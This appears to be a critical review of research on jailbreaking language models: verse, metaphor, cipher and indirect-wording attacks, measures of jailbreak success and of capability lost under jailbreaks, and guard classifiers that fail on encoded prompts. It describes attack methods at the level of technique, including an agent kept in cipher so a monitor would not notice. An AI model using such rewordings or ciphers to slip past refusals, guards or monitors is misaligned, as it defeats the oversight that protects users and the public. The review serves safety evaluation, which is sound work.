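Studies of other refusal failures have found a similar difference between what a model represents and what it does. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common online and 43.9% in rare ones. A measure of harmfulness derived from the common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones, but harmful requests scored lower than they did in the common languages. Artificially strengthening this signal restored refusals in many cases.

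In Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, probes from the original models still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the end of the request, even in a model that answered 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the last position before the answer, however, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models whose refusals had weakened. Cao and colleagues caution that probes can detect information in a model's internal states that the model may not use.

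Testing for a cause requires an intervention, such as activation patching, which replaces some of the activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another. Cheng and colleagues used this method on simple sums. Li and colleagues ran each harmful request in plain form, saved some of the activations and copied them into the run on the restated version. The failure rate fell from 52% to 2% in the model adapted without harmful examples, and from 68% to 8% in the model adapted with them.

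They take this as evidence that the failures occur partly because the plain-language safety pathway is only weakly engaged. They may be right, but the experiment does not isolate harmfulness. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a positive result points to activations that process the difference between the two prompts. Here one prompt was in plain English and the other was not, so the copied activations could have carried the whole request in its familiar form. The model may then have refused for the same reason it refuses a plain request.

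Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that patching in this direction shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, not what is necessary for it. Copying activations from the restated run into the plain run would test whether refusal needs them. Patching harmless requests in the same way would show whether the model still answers them. The published results give only the fall in harmful answers, so some of the patched replies may have been garbled text rather than refusals.

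It is unclear how the models process the restated text. They might translate it internally into something like plain English, or they might use a shallower mapping with little connection to what they have learned about harm. They are probably not just copying, because fewer than a fifth of the words in the commercial models' restated replies had appeared in the restated part of the prompt. In Llama3-8B, switching off the adaptation in the first eight layers cut successful decoding from 85.3% to 2.3% and left performance on plain questions intact. Decoding evidently depends on those layers, but this result does not show what they pass to the later ones. The question matters for defence because, if a model does translate internally, its ordinary safety training could take effect at that stage.

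### How far the result reaches

With 100 requests, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way for GPT-4.1 mini's 74.3% and about six for Claude's 12%. The main experiments used three runs, but on the same 100 requests. Li and colleagues expanded the set to 300 for three models and found similar gaps, but the added requests were rewordings of the originals, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of harm. The requests may also overlap in content. Chao and colleagues warned in 2024 that many collections of harmful requests, including AdvBench, contain duplicates or requests that are impossible to fulfil.

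None of this casts doubt on the largest gaps, which also appeared on requests from HarmBench. Restating those requests raised the failure rate from 14% to 66% for Llama3-8B and from 20% to 67% for GPT-4.1 mini. Gemini's rise was smaller than before, from 1% to 23%. In three-turn conversations, the Llama model adapted without harmful examples failed almost as often on requests in plain words (12.7%) as on restated ones (15.3%).

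The automated labels seem reasonably sound. A person checked 300 of GPT-4.1 mini's restated replies and agreed with the automated judges on 93.3% of them. The failure rate was 70.3% by the judges' labels and 67.7% by the person's, and this 2.6-point difference is trivial compared with the gap of about 60 points.

The more serious limit is that Li and colleagues tried several rules for restating text, but all of them worked on characters. Most of the models had to learn the restated form first, and this learning caused the hardest confounds in the study. People rarely write to a chatbot this way, and the researchers say their conclusions apply most directly to the controlled setting. Verse and metaphor would be a more natural test, because models can already read them.

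## Verse, metaphor and analogy

Language models are trained on a great deal of poetry, so researchers can put a request into verse without first teaching a model a new form. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 25 models from nine companies in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, and had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 requests from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark into verse. On average, the models gave unsafe replies to 62% of the hand-written poems. For the 1,200 benchmark requests, the rate was 43% in verse and 8% in prose.

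### Two averages, one baseline

The published results for the individual models reproduce both averages:

hand-written poems: 1,550 ÷ 25 = 62.0%

automatic poems: 1,076.1 ÷ 25 = 43.0%.

Only the 43% success rate has a plain-language baseline. The study's tables give no success rate for prose versions of the 20 hand-written poems, so it is unclear how much of the poems' 62% success rate comes from the verse. One table calls these poems the "top 20", which suggests that the researchers picked the most successful ones from a larger set.

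Here are some of the models:

| Model | Hand-written poems | 1,200 requests, prose | 1,200 requests, verse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 95% | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 90% | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
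| Average of all 25 | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The averages describe few of the models well. On the automatic poems, eleven models had unsafe-reply rates above 60%, while seven, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, had rates below 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe replies in verse than in prose, so "universal" in the paper's title is too strong. The paper reports increases of up to 18 times, but only Qwen3 Max's rate rose that much. The average rate rose about fivefold.

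Within some model families, the smaller models gave unsafe replies to verse less often. GPT-5 gave unsafe replies to 6.1% of the automatically generated poems, GPT-5 mini to 3.7% and GPT-5 nano to 1.5%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to decode the metaphors, or may refuse anything that looks odd, but they did not test either idea. Asking the models to paraphrase harmless poems would be a simple first test.

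### Models as poets and judges

Three of the 25 models under test also judged the replies, by majority vote. One of the three, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the automatically generated poems. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, warns that this risks circularity, and that outsiders cannot easily check the results because the researchers withheld the poems.

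People labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 replies, or about 1%, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 5%. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between these labels and the judges'. They count any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so the 43% is a poor measure of how useful the answers were.

They also argue that their rates are probably a lower bound because they evaluated conservatively, yet they acknowledge that model judges tend to inflate such rates. It is hard to see how they can be confident that the true rates are higher. The low rate for prose prompts does show that the judges rarely mistook a plain refusal for a harmful answer. But a model given a poem may reply with a literary reading of it, which is harder to judge than a refusal.

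### Taking the poems apart

Queiroz's other main complaint is that the study treats poetry as a single thing and does not separate metre, rhyme, metaphor and so on. Several of the same researchers took up this problem in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), which tested one open model, Qwen3-14B, on nearly the same AILuminate requests. The model gave unsafe replies to 125 of 1,197 requests in prose (10.44%) and 563 of 1,200 in verse (46.92%). Three models again judged the replies, but this time people checked all of them, which makes the gap more credible.

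The result was very different on a smaller set of 20 requests in the same study, where human labelers judged Qwen3-14B's replies unsafe for 7 requests in verse and 6 in prose. The poems appear to be the hand-written ones from 2025, since the number and the four kinds of harm are the same. If so, the prose results provide the missing baseline, at least for one model, and verse made almost no difference. Twenty pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a good reason not to attribute the whole 62% to poetry.

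The researchers used 30 pairs of poems and prose requests to find out which features of a poem matter. They removed one device at a time from poems that had drawn unsafe replies, and added the same device to prose that had drawn safe replies. The devices included alliteration, unusual syntax, rhyme, metre, stanza form and imagery. They then tested some combinations of devices.

On average, changing a device changed the safety label in about 16% of cases, in both directions. No single device was necessary or sufficient. For example, removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe replies into refusals, and adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe replies. But the researchers found that rhyme did not cause those 7 changes. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced some of the alarming words with synonyms.

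The researchers tested word choice directly by putting the harmful terms from the prose back into the poems and taking them out of the prose. These changes consistently altered the safety labels, but swapping in moderately neutral terms did not. Word choice was the only feature with a consistent effect, although the researchers give no count for it.

With 30 pairs, 16% is about five changed labels, and some of those might have changed after any rewording. The tests have no control to show how many, such as a set of edits that leave every poetic device and every alarming word in place.

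Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that verse works because irregularities accumulate and explicit vocabulary is lost. The evidence for the loss of vocabulary is better. In one example, the researchers stripped a poem of its metrical devices and the model kept giving unsafe replies, refusing only once nearly all the poetic devices were gone. By then the request was close to plain prose, so the return of plain wording could explain the refusal on its own. In other versions of the same example, adding or removing purely figurative passages made no difference to safety.

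### What attention patterns can explain

Sorokoletova and colleagues also studied the model's attention. As a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and those weights control how much each one contributes to the calculation. The researchers recorded the weights for the first 50 tokens of each reply and sorted them by three stages of the reply, four groups of layers and six kinds of text in the prompt, such as figurative language, harmful instructions and punctuation. This gave 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 numbers for each prompt.

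A simple classifier trained on these numbers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Similar classifiers trained to predict whether the reply would be unsafe reached 67.3% for prose and 65.8% for verse. Guessing would have scored 50% on the prose sample, which the researchers had balanced, and always guessing "safe" would have scored 53% on the verse. More complex classifiers did no better.

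Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model recognises poetry, and that this recognition is largely separate from whatever makes it refuse. The 98.5% figure is weaker evidence for the first claim than it seems. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and the "punctuation" category included line breaks. A program that only counted line breaks could probably separate the two sets equally well.

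The weak prediction of safety is also hard to interpret. Attention may have little to do with refusal, or the relevant signal may have been lost when the researchers condensed 40 layers, with 40 attention heads each, into 72 numbers. Attention to the harmful instructions was still the most informative feature for predicting safety in both forms. The researchers think much of the computation behind refusal happens in other parts of the network. That would fit the clearer results from linear probes on activations, though those probes only had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Here every request was harmful, and the classifier had to predict whether the reply would be safe.

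As Sorokoletova and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention does not explain a model's predictions, because attention weights correlate only weakly with other measures of a word's importance and very different weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that attention does explain something if the alternative weights must be realistic. Sorokoletova and colleagues use attention only as a diagnostic, which either side could probably accept. Showing that verse-like attention causes unsafe replies would require intervening on the model's activations, which they leave to future work.

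### Abstraction, or missing warning words?

In the train problem, abstraction removed the trains and left an equation. Verse, by contrast, usually keeps the particulars, renames some of them and adds many words. Like full mathematical restatement, it removes most of the original vocabulary.

If the loss of explicit vocabulary is what matters, softer wording should have a similar effect in ordinary prose. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Two model judges and two human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

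These counts are generous because Karne sent each prompt eight times and counted any prompt that drew at least one answer, though the same procedure applied to all three versions. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. For 297 of these, two graders rated at least one answer harmful when measured against the original request, so the model was not simply answering milder questions.

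Guard models also responded to wording. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt requests and 40% of the indirect ones. Karne then left the indirect text unchanged and shifted the guard's activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt wording. The guard had flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, and after the shift it flagged 100% of them. A shift calculated only from harmless requests had nearly as large an effect, so the guard was partly treating bluntness itself as a sign of harm.

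Training may explain why. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained models to refuse harmful requests, then sent them the same requests with the harmful part removed. One model refused 71% of these harmless versions, even though its training had also included harmless requests with answers. Refusals fell to 45% as the researchers reworded the harmless versions to be progressively less like the originals. The rewordings least like the originals also dropped some details, so wording may not account for the whole fall. But the model had learned to refuse some of the harmless language that appeared in harmful requests.

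In one study, indirect wording made some models less likely to give unsafe replies. Zhou and colleagues tested several light changes to requests, including recasting them as indirect or hypothetical questions. This change lowered the rate of unsafe replies from 18.9% to 6.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 14.9% to 7.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate rose by less than one percentage point for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The study used one reply per prompt, and its judge counted only operationally useful content as unsafe. Perhaps more importantly, a hypothetical question can keep every alarming word of the original request.

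Changing only the tone of a request, which may leave most of the alarming words in place, usually had a small effect. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote requests in eleven tones, such as fearful, polite or curious. On the HarmBench requests, the most effective single tone had an average success rate of 13.8%, compared with 10.4% for the original wording. The paper also reports increases of up to 57 percentage points across 16 models, but that figure appears to count a request as a success if any of the eleven tones worked.

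This evidence suggests that verse works mainly by replacing explicit wording, and that the poetic form itself matters little. It does not prove this, because the removal tests were small and Karne used no verse. A better experiment would compare blunt prose, soft prose, blunt verse and soft verse versions of each request, all of equal length. It would also need several models, because a lack of warning words cannot fully explain the results for GPT-5 or the Claude models, which recognised or at least refused most of the poems.

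A later study by the same group, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), reported an average attack success rate of 71.3% for harmful requests placed inside stories. It isolated the effect of style even less well than the earlier work, because it also gave the models an analytical task and published no plain-language baseline.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline. Across 31 models, 3.84% of plain requests succeeded, compared with 36.8% to 64.7% for five literary or scholarly styles. Rates for individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Each style came with an interpretation task meant to create competing objectives, which could explain much of the increase. The researchers also told the judges to mark a reply as unsafe when in doubt.

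### Analogy

An analogy maps a request about one thing onto another. For example, if a problem about trains and a problem about pumps share an equation, someone could ask about the pumps and apply the answer to the trains. Metaphors in verse sometimes work like this, but often they only rename a few things or set a mood.

There is very little direct evidence on analogy. *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* (2026), a survey, mentions an attack that uses metaphor to map harmless things onto harmful ones, and similar attacks on image generators. These attacks show that such prompts can work. No controlled study seems to have separated the effect of the mapping from the effects of losing warning words or of any accompanying instructions. The removal tests on Qwen3-14B come closest, but they varied figurative language in general and did not test whether a consistent mapping matters.

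*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It covers cases in which a model has to piece together a harmful aim from fragments of a long text. This is a different skill from following an analogy, but both require the model to work out an aim that the prompt never states. Two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model gave no unsafe replies when they only had to retrieve the request, but were less reliable when they had to assemble it. The safety training also raised over-refusal from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

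A controlled study of analogy would need three versions of each request: one in plain language, one with neutral substitute words and one with a full mapping. It would also need harmless requests in all three forms, to check that the model can decode them, and a rule for judging replies that stay inside the analogy. A model can answer the question about pumps correctly without connecting it to trains. A judge who sees only that answer would call it safe, but one who also knows the original request might call it harmful.

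## Whether the answers are any use

Most attack success rates don't account for how good the answers are. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published result that translating requests into a rare language succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. They found the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They therefore designed a judge that scores willingness and quality together, and collected 313 harmful requests to use with it. The judge is a language model with written instructions. It decides whether a reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. With those ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

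score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2,

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. A reply with a 4 for specificity and a 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a rambling reply with the lowest rating on both counts.

Five people then rated 1,361 replies for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average. The StrongREJECT judge and HarmBench's classifier each overstated it by an average of only 0.01, even though HarmBench's classifier gives just a yes or a no.

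Souly and colleagues used their judge to test 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. Most methods scored poorly, and usually well below what their inventors had reported. However, for almost every request at least one method worked. Taking the best score for each request gave averages of 0.95 to 0.99, so a patient attacker could still have got good answers. (Those averages are probably a little high, since picking the best of 37 scores also picks out the judge's most generous mistakes.)

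### Convincing and correct

A convincing answer can still be wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 replies in which models gave a deliberately false answer instead of refusing. A judge using StrongREJECT's criteria counted 95.5% as successful jailbreaks. Nobody checked that every reply was false, but it seems unlikely that many were accurate.

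The order of steps had little effect on the same judge's verdicts. Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps in 137 ordinary how-to guides so that at least one step in each came before something it depended on. The judge had passed 136 of the guides in their original order, and the reordering changed its verdict on only 1.5% of those.

Their alternative splits a reply into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, checks their order and gives an overall score. It passed fewer of the deliberately false replies, but still 42.2%. It also rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the replies that three existing benchmarks had labelled successes, and none from a fourth. These samples contained only 49 to 77 replies each, and language models make the decisions at every stage of the method.

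The two judges did about equally well on a separate set of 262 replies with human labels. Perhaps the human labelers could not easily spot a false answer either. Other automated measures disagree more sharply. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack that used fiction succeeded 37.3% of the time by StrongREJECT's criteria but never according to a classifier trained on human preferences.

Accuracy is also the wrong test for some requests. Wu and colleagues point out that a model should refuse to explain how to make a chemical weapon even if its explanation would be wrong.

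### Ability without willingness

A jailbroken model may answer a harmful request poorly because it is holding back or because the jailbreak has made it less capable. To tell these apart, Souly and colleagues ran two tests in which willingness should not have mattered.

The researchers ran two tests of how 37 methods for preventing refusals affect the quality of a model's answers. In the first, they applied the methods to 313 harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had retrained it to undo its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without these methods, so any change in its scores should reflect the quality of its answers. In the second, they applied the methods to 171 harmless exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both tests, the methods that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to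 produce the worst answers.

Part of this trend may come from how the researchers measured refusal. They searched for refusal phrases, so nonsense without those phrases counted as a non-refusal. A method that badly confuses models would therefore appear to prevent refusals while reducing the models' ability. The drop in answer quality is real either way, because it does not depend on the count of refusals.

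### Teaching a model to refuse mathematics

The quality of answers to harmful requests is hard to measure, because grading them takes expertise and researchers usually have no record of how well the model would have answered without its safety training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by taking harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and making models refuse them.

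They did this in three ways. They used system prompts to tell some Llama 3.1 models to refuse the subject, and fine-tuned others on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse. The rewording itself might have made the problems harder, so they kept only those the model could solve when the dangerous subject was replaced with a harmless one, such as unicorns.

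The fine-tuned Llama models refused about 95% of the mathematics problems, and Claude refused 93% of its reworded ones. The researchers then used eight jailbreak methods to get answers and compared the models' accuracy with what it had been before they learned to refuse:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy.

The accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals do not count as wrong answers. This separates the quality of the answers from how often the model refuses, but the accuracy figures being compared may come from different sets of questions. One method got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biology questions, and those it got answers to may not have been typical of the rest.

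The tax, the share of accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. One method, in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt, cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8.5%. Further training to undo the refusals barely lowered accuracy, so the refusal training had not damaged the model's mathematics. Claude lost up to 26% of its accuracy. Across the methods, the tax had no clear connection with how often a jailbreak succeeded.

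The rewriting method that did so much damage here was nonetheless among the most effective in Souly and colleagues' tests. Those tests scored answers on how specific and convincing they were, which may have missed errors that an answer key would catch. The tasks also differ, and small changes to a request hurt arithmetic more than open-ended writing, as they did when Li and colleagues corrupted their restated text. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, but it may sometimes have done so anyway.

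The tax was similarly high for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters under most methods. Harder mathematics did not raise it.

These results were somewhat reassuring because they suggested that people who got past a model's refusals would often get a much worse model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported a similar loss in a stronger model. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The questions have four options, so the lower score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, warned that the difference between the two attacks suggested that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

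### The tax in stronger models

In May 2026, a team at Anthropic that included two of the same researchers tested this in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues). They applied 28 jailbreak methods, 19 of which used ciphers, to harmless questions from five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology. Most of the methods came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. For each method, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. They did the same for the questions without a jailbreak.

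Here are the results, averaged over the five tests:

| Model | Accuracy, no jailbreak | Accuracy, jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

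The last column is the average of the relative losses on the five tests, so it differs slightly from the relative loss calculated from the two average accuracies.

Relative loss is the share of the original accuracy that disappears, and absolute loss is the number of percentage points. The two can point in opposite directions, as they do on a test about planning DNA-cloning experiments:

Haiku 4.5: 57.6 − 39.7 = 17.9 points, and 17.9 ÷ 57.6 = 31.1%

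Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: 97.0 − 73.2 = 23.8 points, and 23.8 ÷ 97.0 = 24.5%.

Opus lost more points than Haiku but a smaller share of its original score. Averaged over all five tests, however, Opus lost less by both measures, with an absolute loss of 7.1 points compared with Haiku's 20.4.

The cloning test also accounts for most of Opus's average loss. On the other four tests, its relative loss averaged 3.5%, and on one of them it lost nothing. The cloning result is uncertain, because the published scores are consistent with a test of only 33 questions.

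### Decoding and reasoning

Much of the difference between the models seems to come from decoding. Zhu and colleagues read records of three models answering the graduate-level science questions and found that success at decoding the input correlated strongly with accuracy (0.793, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Methods without ciphers reduced Haiku's accuracy substantially but had little effect on the stronger models' accuracy.

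Better decoding therefore makes mismatched generalisation more serious, because the model gives better answers once an unfamiliar input has got past its refusals. Li and colleagues' exam scores show the same effect of decoding in a single model, GPT-4.1 mini. Its relative loss on restated questions fell from 100% before adaptation to about 1.5% afterwards.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each test depends on reasoning by comparing a model's accuracy with and without reasoning, using no jailbreak. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points on the graduate-level science questions and 1 point on a test of biological knowledge. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the science questions and 12.0% on the knowledge test.

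They suggest that handling the jailbreak uses up some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up with each step. They did not test this explanation, and five tests are too few to establish the pattern. The finding need not conflict with Nikolić and colleagues' result on harder mathematics, since even easy word problems require some reasoning.

### Why the reassurance no longer holds

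Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost as much accuracy when jailbroken as smaller ones, while Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lost much less. One likely reason is that the two studies covered different ranges of ability. On a biology test that both used, the largest Llama originally scored 82.8%, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model Zhu and colleagues tested, scored 82.2%. Nearly all of the improvement Zhu and colleagues saw came in models more capable than any in the Nikolić study.

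The methods differed too. The most damaging ones in 2025 used a language model to rewrite the prompt, which can lose part of the question that even a capable target model can't recover. The methods in the 2026 study follow fixed rules and mostly keep the whole question, so a model that decodes well enough can recover it.

For someone who wants a harmful answer, the ability a model retains after a jailbreak matters more than the size of the loss. At maximum thinking, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an unimpeded Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. Even if every model lost the same share of its accuracy, a stronger model would usually still give better answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release, not count on jailbreaks causing a large loss of ability. That seems right for capable models. A model like Haiku 4.5 still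 loses a substantial share, about a third, but that is hardly enough to rely on.

### What the exam scores leave out

These are all Claude models, which Anthropic tested itself. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other companies' models but have not checked. They also assume that accuracy on harmless biology questions falls by about as much as the quality of harmful answers would.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate how much a model has decoded. A model that has decoded nothing can still guess, and the two-step prompts gave the answer options in plain words even when the question was in cipher. Correcting for guessing on the graduate-level science questions raises Haiku's relative loss from 39% to 64%, but it raises the loss for Opus 4.6, the stronger model, only from 5.5% to 7.6% at maximum thinking. The main conclusion about Opus 4.6 therefore hardly changes.

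The measured loss of ability may also be too large, because Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over every question, including any that a model refused. If a suspicious-looking prompt led a model to refuse a harmless biology question, the refusal counted as lost ability.

None of the 28 methods turned the question into a poem or a full mathematical problem, and no published study seems to have measured the tax for either. Capable models can already read verse, so it may lower the quality of their answers only slightly. But a metaphor that replaces exact terms could lose details that a technical answer needs. Researchers could measure both effects safely by restating ordinary exam questions in verse or metaphor.

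Losses were much larger in a preliminary experiment with an agent, a model that works through a long task by using tools. Zhu and colleagues used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals and gave it 30 open-ended biology research tasks under each of nine jailbreak methods. Its average score fell by 40% in relative terms, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the multiple-choice tests. The drop ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the method.

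The 40% is hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues wanted the agent to work entirely in cipher, because a monitor would notice plain text, but it stayed in cipher in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. An agent that always stayed in cipher might have done worse. On the other hand, the researchers adapted methods designed for single questions, and an attacker using a method designed for agents might lose less.

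Even an accurate answer may be of little extra use. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks has four criteria, and one is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Unreliable output lowers the rating, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the good answers. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools normally gets the lowest severity rating, however well it works. By that standard, a perfect StrongREJECT score might mean little, since Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in less than an hour.

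### Most methods still met a classifier

Zhu and colleagues measured how much ability models lost under each method separately from whether the method would get past Anthropic's safeguards. To test the safeguards, they ran the methods on 25 harmful biology prompts with three models, and Anthropic's deployed classifier judged each reply together with its prompt. The classifier caught most of the methods nearly every time, including many that reduced the models' accuracy only slightly. Some complex ciphers got through more often, but the models lost about a third of their ability when using them. One automated attack escaped the classifier on 92% to 100% of the prompts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

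## What a guard recovers from an encoded prompt

When an encoded prompt gets past a guard, the guard may have been unable to read it, or it may have recovered the harmful content and still classified it as safe. The attack success rate does not distinguish between these failures. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Unread or Unenforced?* by examining the activations of two open guards. Their study shares authors with the one on mathematical encoding. It covers only guards, not whether a model would have answered the prompts.

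### Better reading or better decisions

A guard that cannot read a prompt cannot detect the harmful content in it. Making the guard stricter about harmful content would not help, and making it more likely to flag anything it cannot read would increase over-refusal. Its reading could be improved by using a more capable underlying model, training on encoded text, or adding a separate step that decodes the prompt first, as in *DecipherGuard* (2025). A guard that recovers the content and still passes the prompt needs to judge that content more accurately.

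Training can improve those decisions. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on indirect, direct and blunt versions of 450 harmful requests. The guard then caught 98% of the indirect test requests that Gemma would answer, up from 24%. But it also began to flag 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests, apparently because it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. When Karne added harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data, this figure fell to about 1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests. All these requests were in ordinary English, which the guard could presumably read before this training.

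Some guards that judge replies treat typical refusal language as evidence that a reply is safe, even when the reply is harmful. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that suppressing a small number of a guard's internal components greatly reduces this error, so retraining may not always be necessary.

The two repairs probably overlap more than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They argue that more training on verdicts cannot fix a guard's failure to read an encoded prompt. But if that training included labelled encoded prompts, the guard might learn to read and judge them at the same time. The distinction is still useful because a developer can use it to determine whether the guard needs any encoded text in its training data.

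### Two readings from one pass

The guards were Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers applied 19 reversible encodings to JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. Twelve of the encodings were ciphers or similar codes, two changed the order of the text, and five were surface encodings, which alter the characters but leave the words in order. A short sentence before each encoded request named the encoding.

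To find out what a guard had recovered, the researchers trained a linear probe on its activations to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text. They applied the same probe, unchanged, to its activations on encoded requests. A probe retrained on encoded requests could have learned any difference between the harmful and harmless ones, even if the guard had decoded nothing. They tried 32 layers and two positions in the text, and used the combination with the highest score.

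The guard's verdict came from the same pass through the network. A guard blocks a request when its score for "unsafe" is higher than its score for "safe", so nobody had to generate a reply or ask another model to judge one. Together the two readings give four categories:

| | Guard blocks | Guard passes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harmful content | Blocked on content | Decoded but not blocked: a failure to act |
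| Probe finds none | Blocked without decoding | Never decoded: a failure to read |

A request counts as decoded if the probe scores it higher than three quarters of the harmless requests in the same encoding. If the probe does not pass a series of checks for an encoding, the researchers call the result unmeasured, so that they don't mistake a faulty probe for a guard that cannot read the encoding.

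### How a probe can seem to read

Suppose a hotel clerk has to sort guests' messages into complaints and thank-you notes, all written in a code that replaces each letter of the alphabet with a symbol. The clerk cannot read the code but notices that complaints tend to be longer, and sorts most of the messages correctly by length.

JailbreakBench offers a similar clue, since its harmful requests average 86 characters and its harmless ones 74. Given one of each, someone who always called the longer one harmful would be right about 65% of the time. Encoding preserves much of this difference, so a probe can score well above chance by detecting length.

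The probe's training included the plain versions of the same requests it was later given in encoded form. It might therefore have matched an encoded request to its plain version by a feature such as layout, and assigned the category it had learned for that request. With only 200 requests and thousands of numbers describing each, the probe could fit them individually.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" always had the same one, and trained probes to predict the labels from a language model's internal states. A linear probe got 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right, compared with 97.2% of parts of speech. A more complex probe got 92.8% of the arbitrary labels and 97.3% of parts of speech, so its high score on parts of speech was little evidence of what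 the model had represented.

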